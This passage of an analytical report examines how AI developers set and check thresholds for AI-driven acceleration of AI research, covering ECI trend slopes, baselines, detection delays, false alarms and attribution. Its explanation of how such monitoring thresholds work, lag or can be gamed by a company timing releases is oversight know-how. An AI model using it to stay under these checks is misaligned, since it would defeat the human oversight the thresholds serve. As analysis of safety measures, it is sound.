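Anthropic first checks whether its models are improving faster overall. If they aren't, it is reasonably sure that AI isn't causing an acceleration. This check is sensible, but it could miss AI's effect if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose good ideas were getting harder to find, and a developer's rate of improvement would have fallen from 14 points a year to 7 without AI. If AI kept the rate at 14, that would be double the rate without AI, but the check would find no acceleration.

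The Anthropic ECI (AECI) trend did bend upwards for Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had to look for the cause. Besides the interviews in which staff credited human research, Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their productivity. On average, they reported getting about four times as much done as they would without AI. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the reported productivity gain.

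We can use those figures to work out how strongly Anthropic thinks productivity affects progress. Suppose

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

where ε measures how much of a productivity gain carries over into progress. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If ε were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would exactly double it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a quantity that is very hard to measure, as well as on staff judging their own productivity correctly.

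Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

The slope of the AECI reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it can't show how the model itself would affect research. Earlier models could have contributed to that work, but Mythos Preview's own contribution would show up only in the scores of later models. Anthropic relied mainly on staff experience to judge whether the model could replace researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the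 model hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

It reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic reported that:

- staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones
- its AECI score was about the same as Mythos 5's, which gave no sign of further acceleration
- internal measures, which combine productivity estimates with data on how much research involves AI, showed no sustained doubling due to AI

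The benefits were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic no longer relied on its automated research tasks because Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model when calculating the slope, although its central score was slightly above Mythos 5's. Including it would probably have lowered the slope, so excluding it didn't help Anthropic avoid the threshold. Mythos 5.1 did not change this in September.

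METR's November estimate makes Anthropic's conclusion less secure, because the estimate is just below the threshold and its interval extends well above. The decision could now depend on whether AI caused the acceleration, which a slope ratio can't show.

### A fixed baseline for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check. An analyst would fit a trend to each company's ECI scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The analyst would then calculate the rate of later progress from two of the company's record-setting models:

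rate = (new score − earlier score) / years between the two models

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the models are at least three months apart. If it releases models more often than that, the analyst compares the newest model with one at least three months older. The analyst should ideally date each model from when it became available inside the company, because otherwise a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold.

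Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's chart. The model scored 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well short of the rule's threshold of five.

This threshold is easy to check but very permissive. A developer that progressed at four times its old pace for two years would make eight years of progress without crossing it. Anterola and colleagues intend it as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept, and any company could adopt a stricter threshold.

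The fixed period matters because a rolling baseline rises with steady acceleration and so hides it. For example, a developer might gain 14 points in one year and then increase its annual gain by half every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
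| 5 | 70.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Progress never reaches double the previous year's level, but it passes a threshold of twice the year 1 level in year 3 and five times that level in year 5.

But a fixed baseline can become outdated. Reasoning models nearly doubled the industry's rate of progress on the ECI, so a twofold threshold based on the years before 2024 could have nearly been met without any automation of research. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem in its policy. In April 2026 it compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By July the policy also required progress to be double the fastest rate the company had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

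Under the July wording, the baseline can rise only through progress that Anthropic attributes mainly to people, so each decision about what caused a fast period also affects the next threshold. For example, if Anthropic counted the faster period since Opus 4.5 as sustained human-led progress, the pace needed to cross the threshold would rise from 31 to about 58 points a year.

### How long before an alarm?

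Even with an agreed baseline, a faster pace takes time to show up in the scores. Suppose a developer's baseline is 14 points a year, and each score could be wrong by about 4.7 points either way. That is half the width of Anthropic's 95% interval for Opus 5. If the pace doubles, the models pull ahead of the old trend by an extra 14 points a year, so

months to leave the error range = 12 × 4.7 / 14 ≈ 4

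| New pace | Extra points per month | Months until the lead exceeds 4.7 points | Progress made by then, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 8 | 12 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 4 | 8 months |
| 5 times | 4.7 | 1 | 5 months |

Four months is an optimistic estimate for detecting a doubled pace. By then, the expected score only just reaches the edge of the error range, so the measured score has about an even chance of falling short. The developer would need to wait nearly six months for a four-in-five chance of detection. Uncertainty in the old trend would add to the delay, as would waiting for a new model to test. Using the same tests for every model would shorten the delay because some errors cancel out.

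A one-off jump can also trigger this alarm. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead would have triggered it immediately, but the pace of progress on the AECI had not doubled, at least up to September.

### Late alarms and false ones

A developer can wait for more models before raising an alarm, but waiting is risky if the acceleration is real. If the pace has doubled, every four months of delay brings eight months of progress at the old rate. Some protections in Anthropic's plan, such as much stronger security against model theft, could take a long time to build, and improving security after a theft doesn't undo it.

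False alarms also cause harm. A developer might delay a useful model or divert researchers while its competitors carry on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as having "a real competitive cost". Repeated false alarms could also lead staff and governments to ignore a real one. The detection method that Ho and colleagues simulated produced many false alarms.

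If L is the harm from missing a real acceleration and F is the cost of responding to a false one, it is worth responding when

probability that the acceleration is real > F / (F + L)

If missing a real trend break would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% probability of a break is enough to justify a response. The required probability is lower still for responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as testing more often or asking outsiders to examine the evidence. Halting a training run over a false alarm would do far more harm, so it needs better evidence. This is a good argument for several thresholds with increasingly demanding responses. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds of this kind.

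The size of the multiple matters too. After three months, a fivefold pace puts a developer 14 points above a 14-point-a-year trend, while a doubled pace puts it only 3.5 points above. OpenAI's fivefold threshold should therefore produce fewer false alarms than a twofold one, but a developer could make a lot of progress before reaching it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates about three years' worth. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace is 35 months of progress. Three months at that pace would be 15 months of progress.

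### Who grades the test, and what caused the change?

The same post points out that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or how to compare one with another. It also says that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report that had no outside evaluators. A company could therefore choose the measure, run the test and interpret the result itself.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over a different threshold, involving claims that OpenAI failed to apply required safeguards when GPT-5.3-Codex reached its "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. Whether or not OpenAI was right, a threshold is a weak check on a company that can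 decide alone when safeguards are required.

Anthropic has involved outsiders more by letting METR and Epoch AI test Mythos Preview before its release. But it publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons, and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgement that the model couldn't replace researchers. A threshold based on public ECI scores would reduce the reliance on unpublished measures and internal judgement, but it wouldn't have helped with Mythos Preview, which has no public ECI score.

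Outside measurement doesn't establish what caused an acceleration either. Suppose more compute makes progress 1.5 times as fast and AI assistance makes it another 1.33 times as fast, doubling the pace overall. On a logarithmic scale, AI assistance accounts for about 41% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether that share makes the acceleration "substantially attributable" to AI. Real effects would be harder to separate, because developers use extra compute to run more AI assistants and use those assistants to decide which experiments should get compute.

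Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks are also rising unusually fast, and whether the compute used for training or experiments has jumped. They also argue that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, because cyber and biological risks would grow sooner. Anthropic requires AI to be a cause because hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop.

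Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different decisions. Someone preparing defences against cyberattacks needs to know how fast capabilities are improving, while someone predicting whether the acceleration will reinforce itself needs to know what is causing it. A developer could investigate and strengthen its defences based on speed alone, then use evidence about the cause to decide whether to do more.

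### Absolute levels as an alternative

Progress can also reach a dangerous level without any break in the trend. In that case, models would never cross a threshold based only on acceleration, however capable they became. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem, because a model that could replace the company's researchers would reach the threshold at any rate of progress.

The post on OpenAI's red line proposes halting when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months, or about 333 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 4.8 doublings short of that. Even without another speed-up, AI would reach two months around October 2027 at a doubling time of 129 days, or around April 2027 at 89 days.

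OpenAI has also proposed shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. It favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

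An absolute level removes the need to choose a baseline or identify a cause, but someone still has to decide which level is dangerous. The rate of progress remains useful for deciding how far below that level to act:

score at which to act = dangerous score − points gained per year × years needed to prepare

If preparation takes six months, a developer whose models gain 14 points a year should start preparing when they score 7 points below the dangerous level. If the pace doubles, it should start at 14 points below.
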